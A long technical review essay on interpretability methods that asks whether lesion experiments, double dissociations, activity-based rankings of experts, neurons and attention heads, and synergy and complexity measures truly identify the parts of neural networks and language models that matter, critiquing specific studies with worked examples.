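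Small networks can break this rule because a single unit may act as a module. Bullinaria found that in a network with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancelled. Losing one of them could change the answer abruptly. Such contributions were rare in a network with 100 hidden units. Double dissociations in small networks became single dissociations as the networks grew, but avoiding double dissociations could take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

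Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In Plaut's simulations, random damage to either pathway sometimes caused the opposite deficit from the usual one. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-route network whose apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve of lesion results. Chance is a particular problem in patient studies, because the clearest dissociations get the most attention.

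McClelland and Lupyan found opposite deficits even without two lesion sites. They trained one network to form the past tense of regular and irregular verbs, and it got every verb right. They then trained it again under two different impairments:

| Impairment during training | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missing from 60% of the examples | 38% | 97% |

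The second impairment imitates a child who often cannot hear the "-ed" ending, and it leaves the network's connections intact. Neither impaired network had separate parts for regular and irregular verbs. Because both impairments were present from the start of training, the result is a warning about developmental disorders more than about ablations of trained networks. McClelland and Lupyan do not defend the simulation as a realistic model of any child.

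### Ruling out the alternatives

Researchers can rule out several of these explanations in an artificial network. Repeating each lesion with many random draws shows whether the difference between two sites holds on average, and varying the amount of damage shows whether both deficits could come from one resource. Training a larger version of the network tests whether the result depends on the network being small. A double dissociation that persists in all these tests is good evidence that the two sites contribute differently to the two sets of test items.

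It still does not show that the network divides the items according to the researcher's labels. In Plaut's network, concreteness mattered only because concrete words had more features. If that explanation is right, the dissociation should disappear when both kinds of word have the same number of features. Bullinaria describes a similar confusion in Marchman's model of the past tense, where regular verbs were more vulnerable to damage than irregular ones. The irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often during training, and in Bullinaria's simulations a large enough difference in frequency reversed the usual advantage of regular items.

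Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative if it conflicts with a particular model's predictions. For example, WB's loss of the ability to read invented words is difficult to reproduce in some network models of reading.

A suitable test of a modularity metric would form groups from the wiring alone and check whether pairs of groups produce double dissociations more often than matched controls do. Hod and colleagues had already measured how much accuracy dropped for every class after each lesion, so they could have compared pairs of groups this way without further ablations.

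## Do activity measures find the parts a model relies on?

Researchers can also group a network's parts by how they respond, without looking at the connections between them. In large models, they rank experts, attention heads or units by how often or how strongly each one is active, or by how differently it responds to two kinds of input. These metrics extend the idea behind class selectivity and score each part on its own activity, unlike the synergy ranking of heads, which depends on pairs. Engineers use these rankings to decide which parts of a model to delete, and scientists use them to argue that a model has a specialised system for language or social reasoning.

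### Busy experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores every expert in a layer for the current token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by a routing weight, which grows with the expert's score, and adds up the results. To make a model smaller, engineers often permanently delete some experts, which is called pruning, and use activity statistics to choose which ones.

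Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four of these statistics: how often an expert runs, how large its activations are, how much they vary, and its average routing weight when it runs. They used three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) that choose four to eight of 60 or 64 experts for each token. At each of 200 token positions, they took the experts that were running, zeroed the one that scored highest on the metric, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring one. If the metric is valid,

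Δ(highest-scoring expert) − Δ(lowest-scoring expert)

should be reliably positive. They reported its average divided by its standard deviation, a measure of effect size called Cohen's d.

None of the four metrics passed in any of the 60 tests, which covered five layers in each of three models. The effect size was always below 0.23, and its sign varied from layer to layer. For activation size, which earlier work found to be the best of 16 criteria for dropping experts, the effect size never reached 0.16 in either direction.

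Engmann and colleagues included a control to check that the test could detect a real effect. They ranked the experts by their routing weights for the particular token rather than an average over many tokens. This ranking passed in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect size of 0.231, but in none of the other 14 tests. The best result for any of the four metrics, in Qwen's last layer, was similar. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.08 to 0.36, against 0.09 to 0.37 for the control, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because a second statistical test disagreed. With 200 positions, a measured effect must be at least about 0.22 to pass the corrected threshold, so the audit would usually miss a true effect of 0.2. The metrics could therefore still be weak predictors, although the audit rules out strong prediction.

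Redundancy helps explain the result. Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of the eight running experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average in the layers they tested among the first ten of OLMoE's 16. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. They concluded that pruning works because removing almost any choice of experts from the earlier layers is harmless, not because the metrics identify the dispensable ones.

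That conclusion goes beyond what they tested. Pruning removes an expert from every token, so its cost is roughly

share of tokens on which the expert runs × average damage when it is missing

How often an expert runs can be a good guide to pruning, even though it fails a test that compares only experts running on the same token. If one expert runs on 20% of tokens and another on 2%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each token where it would have run, then removing the first raises the average loss ten times as much. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly refute pruning methods, which also retrain the model afterwards.

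A single expert can strongly affect a model's output on particular inputs. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes zeroing the expert with the largest routing weight in one layer after the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the largest shift among the prompts reported, so it should not be taken as typical.

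### What routing reflects

An expert that runs mostly on medical text looks like a medical specialist, but Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a simpler explanation. A router calculates its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it at that layer, by a fixed matrix P. For two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂,

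difference in scores = P(h₁ − h₂)

Tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and therefore go to similar experts. Medical texts may therefore share experts simply because the model represents them similarly. But two very different hidden states can also get the same scores if they differ only in directions that the matrix ignores. Wang and colleagues confirmed both patterns in five models.

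Wang and colleagues also collected solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions, and compared which experts processed them. Different models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions. In gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts in the late layers while the model was reading them. They then kept only the 12 of 32 experts that ran most often on a single paragraph. Doing this in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10% but raised it substantially on text that models had generated in response, so counting usage on prompts had missed experts that the model needed for writing.

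This does not make the experts interchangeable. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, added a constant to chosen experts' router scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B so that those experts always ran. When they sent the colon in a line of computer code to the experts that normally process colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote next. With random experts, digits made up 2%. Promoting the experts most often used for religious words made those words 3.7 times as probable as promoting experts that ran equally often, and 6.6 times as probable as promoting experts with equally large outputs. Frequency and output size therefore leave out much of what distinguishes one expert from another. However, these experiments increase an expert's influence instead of removing it, so they show what the expert can do but not whether the model relies on it.

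### The language network

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a functional localiser. They record brain activity while the person reads sentences and lists of non-words, and select the places that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, a preprint of which appeared in November 2024, applied this method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all twelve items long, and scored every unit in the output of every layer by

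t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences/240 + variance for non-words/240)

A unit that averages 3 on sentences and 2 on non-words, with a variance of 1 on each, scores about 11. The highest-scoring units, up to 1% of the total, formed the model's "language network". In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 1,310 units.

Zeroing 0.125% of the units lowered performance on three language benchmarks in the ten models tested, with an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. When 1% were zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were zeroed instead.

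The result shows that the selected units matter, but not that they serve language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, and so fails at every task posed in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic and reason.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offered another explanation for the damage. Language models contain a few outlier neurons whose activity is up to 20 times larger than that of others in the same layer, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argued that a localiser based on differences in activity tends to pick these neurons because their activity is so large, and that zeroing them would harm the model even if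 they had nothing to do with language.

The first half of this argument is doubtful because a unit's scale does not affect t. Multiplying the example unit's activity by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the formula equally, so it still scores about 11. But an outlier that responds slightly but consistently more to sentences will also score highly, and zeroing it disturbs later layers far more than zeroing an ordinary unit. A random control set contains few outliers, so comparison with random units cannot rule out this effect. Units matched for size of activity would be a better control.

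Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that preserved at least 85% of a model's performance on a task. They studied five models on five language tasks (grammatical or word-level) and five tasks that required reasoning or knowledge. Two language circuits typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a language circuit and a reasoning or knowledge circuit, so there was little sign of a single language network. Yet language circuits performed better on other language tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, which suggests that circuits can perform similar functions with mostly different connections.

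### Units for grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) partly answer the objection about outliers in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a later study that Tuckute also worked on. They replaced the contrast between sentences and non-words with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They had 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena and selected the top 1% of units for each phenomenon in seven models.

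When they gave random labels to grammatical sentences and selected units from two separate halves, the two sets shared only 1.03% of their units, about what chance would produce. This shows that the method does not favour outliers whatever the contrast, but an outlier could still respond to real grammatical errors. Their mean ablation results are stronger evidence against the outlier explanation. Mean ablation leaves a unit's large average activity in place, yet applying it to the selected units still damaged the models' grammatical judgements more than applying it to random ones. This evidence covers these grammar units, but not the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected.

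In the main experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the pairs to select units, then zeroed those units while testing the model on the other half. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma, and without Gemma the average would be 5.4.

The selection was also stable. The units chosen from one half of a phenomenon's sentences overlapped by 63% to 95% with those chosen from the other half. But removing the units did not damage performance significantly more for phenomena whose units were more consistent. So a unit can respond reliably to a kind of error without contributing much to the model's judgement of it.

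The same units did tend to respond to related rules. The sets of units for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and pronoun-noun agreement, overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%, but with the sets for other phenomena by only 6% to 8%. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, while ablating random neurons changed it in 4.5%.

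### Reasoning about minds and numbers

Localisers for other abilities have done worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more from neuroscience. One is meant to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, by comparing responses to stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. The other compares responses to hard and easy arithmetic. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in only four of ten models for theory of mind and three of ten for arithmetic.

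*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and five models that also process images. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower performance significantly more than zeroing random units. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units lowered performance significantly more than zeroing the top ones. Zeroing units from the arithmetic localiser also lowered performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing units from the theory-of-mind localiser did.

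The theory-of-mind localiser used only ten stories of each kind, which is likely a problem. It always selects exactly 1% of units, just as clustering always sorts units into modules. Even if no unit responded to false beliefs, about 1% would pass a one-in-a-hundred significance threshold by chance.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used 1,400 items covering false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions and communication. In 20 models, they compared the selected theory-of-mind units with an equal number of control units, whose activity differed least between the two conditions. Ablating the theory-of-mind units harmed theory-of-mind tasks slightly more overall than ablating the controls. The harm was 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, 0.06 more than for the controls, so ablating the controls did about three-quarters as much harm. Three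 of the eight localisers accounted for most of the difference. In some models, ablating the theory-of-mind units also impaired tracking of where objects were, so these units may support something more general than reasoning about minds.

### Chinese and English neurons

Researchers also look for neurons that serve a particular language. One common score, which *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes, starts from how often a neuron is active in each language. Dividing these frequencies by their total gives a share p for each language, and the score is their entropy:

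entropy = −Σ p ln p

If a neuron is active on 30% of Chinese tokens and 10% of English ones, dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which have an entropy of 0.56. Equal activity in both languages gives the maximum entropy of 0.69, and activity in only one gives 0. A neuron with low entropy is classed as language-specific, but the formula doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model's output.

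*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two other neuron rankings in an audit of 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One ranking uses the difference in a neuron's activity between Chinese and English, and the other multiplies its activity by the slope of the loss to estimate how much zeroing the neuron would change the loss. Wu and colleagues zeroed the top neurons for each language and measured the loss on 44 new sentences per language. The selectivity of each language's neurons is the increase in loss on that language minus the increase on the other.

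With the slope-based ranking, Chinese neurons were significantly selective in all 17 models, but English neurons in only five. With the activity ranking, Chinese and English neurons were each significantly selective in seven of nine models. By this count the asymmetry disappears, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flipping. Someone who used only the slope-based ranking might have concluded that these models have a separate system for Chinese but usually not for English.

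A difference in fragility could produce that asymmetry. If every ablation harms Chinese by an extra amount f, the Chinese neurons look more selective by f and the English neurons less selective by the same amount, so adding the two selectivities cancels f. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the selectivities are +9.8 and −0.7, which add up to +9.1. This sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, and it is much better evidence of language-specific neurons than either selectivity alone.

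### Attention heads in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Biologists have used its attention patterns to infer which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how closely their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships, then removed heads and tested how well the model predicted which genes would change when experimenters suppressed another gene. The score is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

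| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Removing random heads caused a significant loss, but none of the losses from removing top-ranked heads was significant. Removing top-ranked heads did affect the model, changing its raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

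The location of the heads may explain part of this. The intact model's score of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov reports for predictions read directly from attention in layer 13, and the heads that best matched the database were concentrated in late layers. If the ablation experiments used the same readout, removing heads in later layers could not affect the score, while a random set would include earlier heads whose removal could. That would also explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. Removing a random set with as many heads in each layer as the best-matching set would test this. The task may also be a poor way to find the heads the model relies on, since the variation in a gene's activity between cells predicts the affected genes better (0.881) than the model's attention does.

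### Why some rankings pass

The clearest success comes from a score that takes account of the model's output. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers, such as "the key" and "the keys" before a verb. They scored each neuron by attribution patching, the slope-based shortcut for estimating an ablation's effect. Here the ablation replaces the neuron's activity with its activity on the altered prompt, and the effect is the change in the model's preference between the two answers. They then took the 0.1% of neurons that scored highest for one task, replaced their activity with their activity on altered prompts, and tested the model on a different task.

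| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

An estimate of ablation effects should predict damage on the task used to calculate it. A test of functional specialisation is whether the damage also extends to other tasks in the same domain while largely sparing tasks outside it, because nothing guarantees that pattern.

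The choice of contrast probably matters as much as the slope. Sentences and non-words differ in almost everything a language model processes, and the units that distinguish them were necessary for every task. A pair such as "the key" and "the keys" isolates one distinction, and removing the resulting neurons did little harm to reasoning. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used closely matched pairs, and their units, chosen without any information about the slope, passed on average. The theory-of-mind stories were less closely matched, and there were far fewer of them in the tests that failed.

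Even a ranking that closely follows the output can fail when many parts do the same work. Rankings by routing weight failed this way in most layers of the mixture-of-experts models. Redundancy also makes the choice of units partly arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that a probe had selected because they predicted false answers. The probe was designed to use as few neurons as possible, so when several carried nearly the same signal, it kept one and discarded the others. The selected neurons came from highly correlated clusters, and only some of them reappeared when the researchers resampled the data. Such a neuron can accurately predict a false answer, but removing it may change little while the rest of its cluster remains.

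## Do measures of integration, complexity and timescale hold up under lesions?

Neuroscientists also measure how activity in different parts of a brain combines and unfolds over time, and some have proposed such measures as signs of consciousness. Researchers have tried three of these measures on artificial networks that they also damaged: synergy between parts, the complexity of a network's response to a disturbance, and how long a unit's activity depends on earlier input. These experiments test how the networks function, not whether they have experiences.

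### Synergy and redundancy

The unit of information is the bit, the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. Partial information decomposition splits what two sources, A and B, reveal about a target into four amounts:

information from A and B together = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

The information from A alone is the redundancy plus the amount unique to A, and the same goes for B. Together with the total information from A and B, this gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the unknowns separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of the amounts that A and B each provide alone.

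The table applies this rule to three targets. In the first column, A and B are independent coin flips and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the second, B is a copy of A and the target is that same bit.

| Bits of information | Exclusive-or | Copied bit | Target records both of two independent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
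| From both together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique to A, unique to B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns are as expected, but the last is not. Two independent flips share no information, and each contributes its own bit to the target, so the natural answer is one unique bit from each. The rule instead gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources.

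### Pairs of heads over time

Attention heads have no obvious external target, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the heads' own later activity as the target. They recorded the strength of every head's output while a model responded to each of 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to inventing a sport for Mars. They then measured how much information the values for two heads at one token carry about both values at the next. Integrated information decomposition classifies this information at each of the two tokens as redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. The synergy-redundancy rank uses only two terms, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both.

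Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the cluster of high-ranking parts in the middle layers the synergistic core. They found it among the heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and among the experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They compare it to a similar core in the human brain that three of them reported earlier with other colleagues.

The weakness in the table's last column carries over to this measure. Suppose each of two heads carries *a* bits about its own next value and nothing about the other head's. Applying the rule to all 16 terms gives

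persistent redundancy = 0

persistent synergy = 2*a*

and some of the other terms are negative, which keeps the total at 2*a*. A head whose output strength changes slowly and independently of other heads can therefore rank as highly synergistic, even though the pair reveals nothing beyond what the two heads reveal separately. The gradual emergence of the core in Pythia-1B, the model they followed through training, does not rule this out, because training could also make the activity of middle-layer heads more persistent. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing synergy in time series with a version in which the researcher has cut the series into blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling each head's blocks separately would preserve most of its persistence but break any relationship between heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison.

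*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) provides some independent support for the claim that early layers are redundant. It applied a different measure to heads in the first layer of models including GPT-2 and BERT, and classed every group of three heads it evaluated as redundant. Results for the first layer alone cannot show that middle layers are different.

### Removing the core

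Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues first disabled heads or experts one after another, from the most synergistic to the most redundant, and compared this with five random orders. They gave the damaged model the text that the intact model had written and compared the two models' probabilities for each next token:

divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the damaged model's. If the intact model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the damaged one gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19 nats. In all four models, removing parts in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them in random order.

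A large change in output isn't necessarily harmful, so they also measured accuracy on the MATH mathematics benchmark. This time they added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the 25% most redundant heads or a random selection. Noise in the synergistic heads lowered accuracy the most, and noise in the redundant heads lowered it the least.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, independently found the same ordering. They computed the score from ten school mathematics problems, subtracting average redundancy from average synergy instead of subtracting ranks. They then removed more and more heads and measured accuracy on problems of the same kind. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the most synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the most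 redundant heads first. They report the same trend in four other models.

### Special heads or special layers?

Neither group matched its random heads to the synergistic ones by layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues drew theirs from the whole model. Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from the experiment, which removes the most extreme differences in depth, but drew from all the remaining layers. Since the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, both experiments also compare middle layers with the rest of the model.

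When Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers, removing the middle ones tended to disturb later computation the most. Ranking heads purely by how close they are to the middle might therefore give similar results without measuring synergy.

Concentrated damage may also be harder for a model to compensate for. In a model with 40 layers of 10 heads each, if the 100 most synergistic heads filled ten adjacent layers, removing them would leave those layers with no attention. Removing 100 heads at random would leave about three-quarters of the heads in every layer, including many that might do similar work to the missing ones.

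The experiments therefore support the claim that heads in the middle layers matter, but they don't show that the synergy score picks out the important heads within a layer. A better test would remove the more synergistic half of each layer's heads and compare the damage with that from removing the other half, so that both sets had the same size and distribution over layers. Without such a control, Riedl and Rosas (the latter of whom also worked on the original study) go too far in describing the core as "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration.

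The same problem affects a more unusual test, in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

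Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation, which any part of the model can do. But they also used different data sets for the two kinds of training. For reinforcement learning, they reported each run's best result from several checkpoints in the second half of training, which tends to favour the condition whose results fluctuate most. Middle layers may also be a better place to train, regardless of how synergistic their heads are.

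### What synergy predicts about damage

Synergistic parts are usually expected to matter because losing either of two parts destroys any information that exists only in their combination. This reasoning also predicts how the damage from removing both parts compares with the sum of the separate losses, which the experiments on the core did not test. As in the two-unit networks discussed earlier, a network that computes the exclusive-or of two units needs both, so removing both does less damage than that sum. A network with two copies of the same bit needs only one, so removing both does more. Pairs of heads with high synergy should behave like the first network, and pairs with high redundancy like the second. Checking this for pairs within the same layers would test the metric much more directly than removing large groups does.

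Some researchers use "synergy" when removing both parts does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, which reverses its meaning in both of these examples. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected feed-forward parts of medical language models, separately and together. It calls a joint effect larger than the sum "synergy" and a smaller one "redundancy". In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum, which it interprets as redundancy. But the joint effect would also be smaller than the sum if both parts were needed.

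The prediction that redundant heads are safe to remove also depends on another copy of their information surviving. Damaging the most redundant quarter of a model's heads all at once may leave no intact copy of some information. Doing so caused relatively little harm, which suggests either that enough copies remained or that the heads' shared activity was unimportant for mathematics.

### Agents with a shared workspace

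In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built the mechanism of interest into small artificial agents and then damaged it. The agents moved around a grid, saw brief cues and had to report them later. They learned by imitating a program that always output the correct action. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the experiments concern only whether information is available for report and action.

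The simplest agent reacted to its current view, and a second had a recurrent memory. A third added a workspace, inspired by the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The workspace had four slots of 16 numbers each, and the agent chose its actions from their combined contents. A fourth also had a self-model, inspired by theories that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. The self-model summarised the workspace, the recurrent memory and the action the agent was about to take.

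Phua measured how widely information was shared with a global broadcast index. For each slot, it calculates what share of the slot's total similarity to the others comes from each of them:

index for a slot = 1 − sum of the squared shares

Phua then averages the result over slots and time. The index was 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 after Phua disabled two of them, which Phua interprets as a loss of broadcasting. But the formula nearly guarantees these values. With four slots in use, each slot has three others, so equal shares give the maximum of 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. With two slots, each has only one other, whose share is 1, so the index is 1 − 1² = 0 even if the two slots share everything. To compare workspaces of different sizes, Phua would have to divide the index by its maximum for that number of slots, but for two slots that maximum is zero.

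### Why complexity fell

The perturbational complexity index comes from research on patients. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response across the scalp and measure how hard it is to compress. The response is more complex in people who are awake than in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. A high value is supposed to require both integration, so the disturbance spreads, and differentiation, so areas respond differently from one another.

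Phua's version for artificial agents injects a pulse of noise into the workspace, records the states that follow, converts each number in them to 0 or 1 and compresses the result. The complexity is the size of the compressed record. A repetitive record such as 01010101 compresses to a smaller size than an irregular one of the same length, so it counts as less complex.

If complexity tracked integration, the agent with a workspace should have scored highest, because the workspace connects everything else. It scored lowest:

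| Agent | Complexity (mean ± standard deviation over 20 seeds) |
|---|---|
| Reacts to current view only | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent memory | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

Phua offers three explanations. First, a shared signal makes different parts of the network behave alike, so their records repeat one another. If eight units follow the same signal, their compressed records take up little more space than one unit's would. Second, the workspace may pull the network back towards a few stable patterns after a disturbance. Third, the simpler agents may produce irregular activity because they are failing at the task, and irregular activity is hard to compress whether or not it means anything.

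Phua did not test these explanations separately. A more basic problem is that the two simpler agents have no workspace, so Phua cannot have disturbed and recorded the same thing in all three. The agent with the highest score has no memory, so a disturbance can outlast a single step only by changing what the agent does and therefore what it sees next. Its high complexity can hardly reflect integration over time. The result is good evidence that this measure cannot rank different architectures by integration, but it is little evidence for or against the original index, which is used to compare states of the same kind of brain. It is also not a lesion result, because Phua compared separately trained agents.

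As a partial remedy, Phua subtracted the complexity on failed trials from that on successful ones. Phua then used the measures to predict how much accuracy agents lost in unfamiliar conditions. The broadcast index accounted for about 15% of the variation, and the corrected complexity added about 2 percentage points. Higher values of both measures went with larger losses, so a high score on either did not indicate a more robust agent.

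### Lesions with a built-in result

Phua lesioned the agent's self-model by replacing its output with zeros. The agent had to give its confidence after answering, and Phua measured how often it was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.50. The figure was 0.92 with the self-model intact and exactly 0.50 for all 20 seeds after the lesion, while accuracy on the task barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage can identify things they say they cannot see.

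However, both halves of this result follow from the agent's wiring, so they provide no evidence that judging one's own accuracy requires a self-model in general. The part of the agent that computed confidence received input only from the self-model. Once that input was always zero, its output stayed constant at about 0.54, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy survived because, in this experiment, the agent chose its actions directly from the workspace. Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, but that would require a second lesion that harmed accuracy and spared confidence.

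Disabling the workspace instead is a slightly better test, because the self-model still received the recurrent memory and the intended action. The confidence measure fell from 0.86 to 0.49 (0.86 rather than 0.92 because Phua counted seeds with no errors as 0.50). The remaining inputs could have carried some information about whether the answer was right, but the trained agent evidently could not use it.

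The main workspace experiment has a similar problem. Agents had to remember two cues, which Phua sent only through the workspace. With four slots, agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes, and with no slots they never did, as the wiring requires. The two simpler agents also did badly, because they never received the cues.

The intermediate lesion, which left two of the four slots working, cut success to 28.1%, even though two slots should be enough for two cues. This may reflect a shortage of capacity, as Phua concludes, or an off-distribution effect, because the agents had learned to choose actions using four working slots. Training new agents with two slots from the start would distinguish these explanations. In a smaller experiment with five seeds, Phua found that a simple classifier could still read the cue from the agents' internal activity at every capacity except zero,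 with little sign of a decline. The agents apparently still had the information but often failed to use it.

One control did prevent the false conclusion that an agent's self-model filtered out noise. Phua added noise to the workspace and found that accuracy in the agent without a self-model fell to 75% when the noise was only 4% as large as the normal signal. The agent with a self-model stayed above 80% even with noise at 50%. But this advantage remained when Phua switched the self-model off and let the agent act directly from the workspace, so it must come at least partly from some other difference in the agent's design or training.

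### How long earlier words matter

An earlier study, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020), tested a measure of timescale with better-matched controls. It examined how long each unit's activity continued to depend on earlier words in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and carries an internal state forward.

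Chien and colleagues took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that had ", and" in the middle. The network read the second half of each sentence after either its real first half or one of 30 unrelated passages. Because the words after the "and" were identical, any difference in a unit's activity had to come from the earlier text. They fitted a smooth curve to this difference and defined the unit's timescale as the number of words the curve took to fall halfway to its final level. If the curve starts at 0.8, passes 0.4 after five words and eventually reaches zero, the unit's timescale is five words.

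About 70% of the 635 measurable units in the upper layer had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. The measure was fairly stable, as timescales from Wikipedia sentences correlated at 0.82 with those from the novel. It also agreed with earlier work, since a unit that other researchers had linked to sentence structure had a timescale of about seven words. But most timescales dropped to nearly zero when a full stop replaced the comma and the word "and", so a unit's timescale describes how it behaves within a sentence and is not a fixed property.

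Chien and colleagues then used the network's connections to pick out two small groups of units. For the first, they kept only the strongest connections and repeatedly discarded units with fewer than five of them. This left nine densely linked units, mostly with medium or long timescales, which they called controllers. The second group, which they called integrators, consisted of ten other units with long timescales and connections close to the network's average pattern.

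They ablated each group, then separately ablated the same number of random units from the same layer, and compared how much the probability of the correct next word fell. The table gives each difference as Cohen's d.

| Units ablated | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | More damage than random units (4.85) | Less damage (0.67) |
| Integrators | Less damage than random units (2.50) | Slightly more damage (0.34) |

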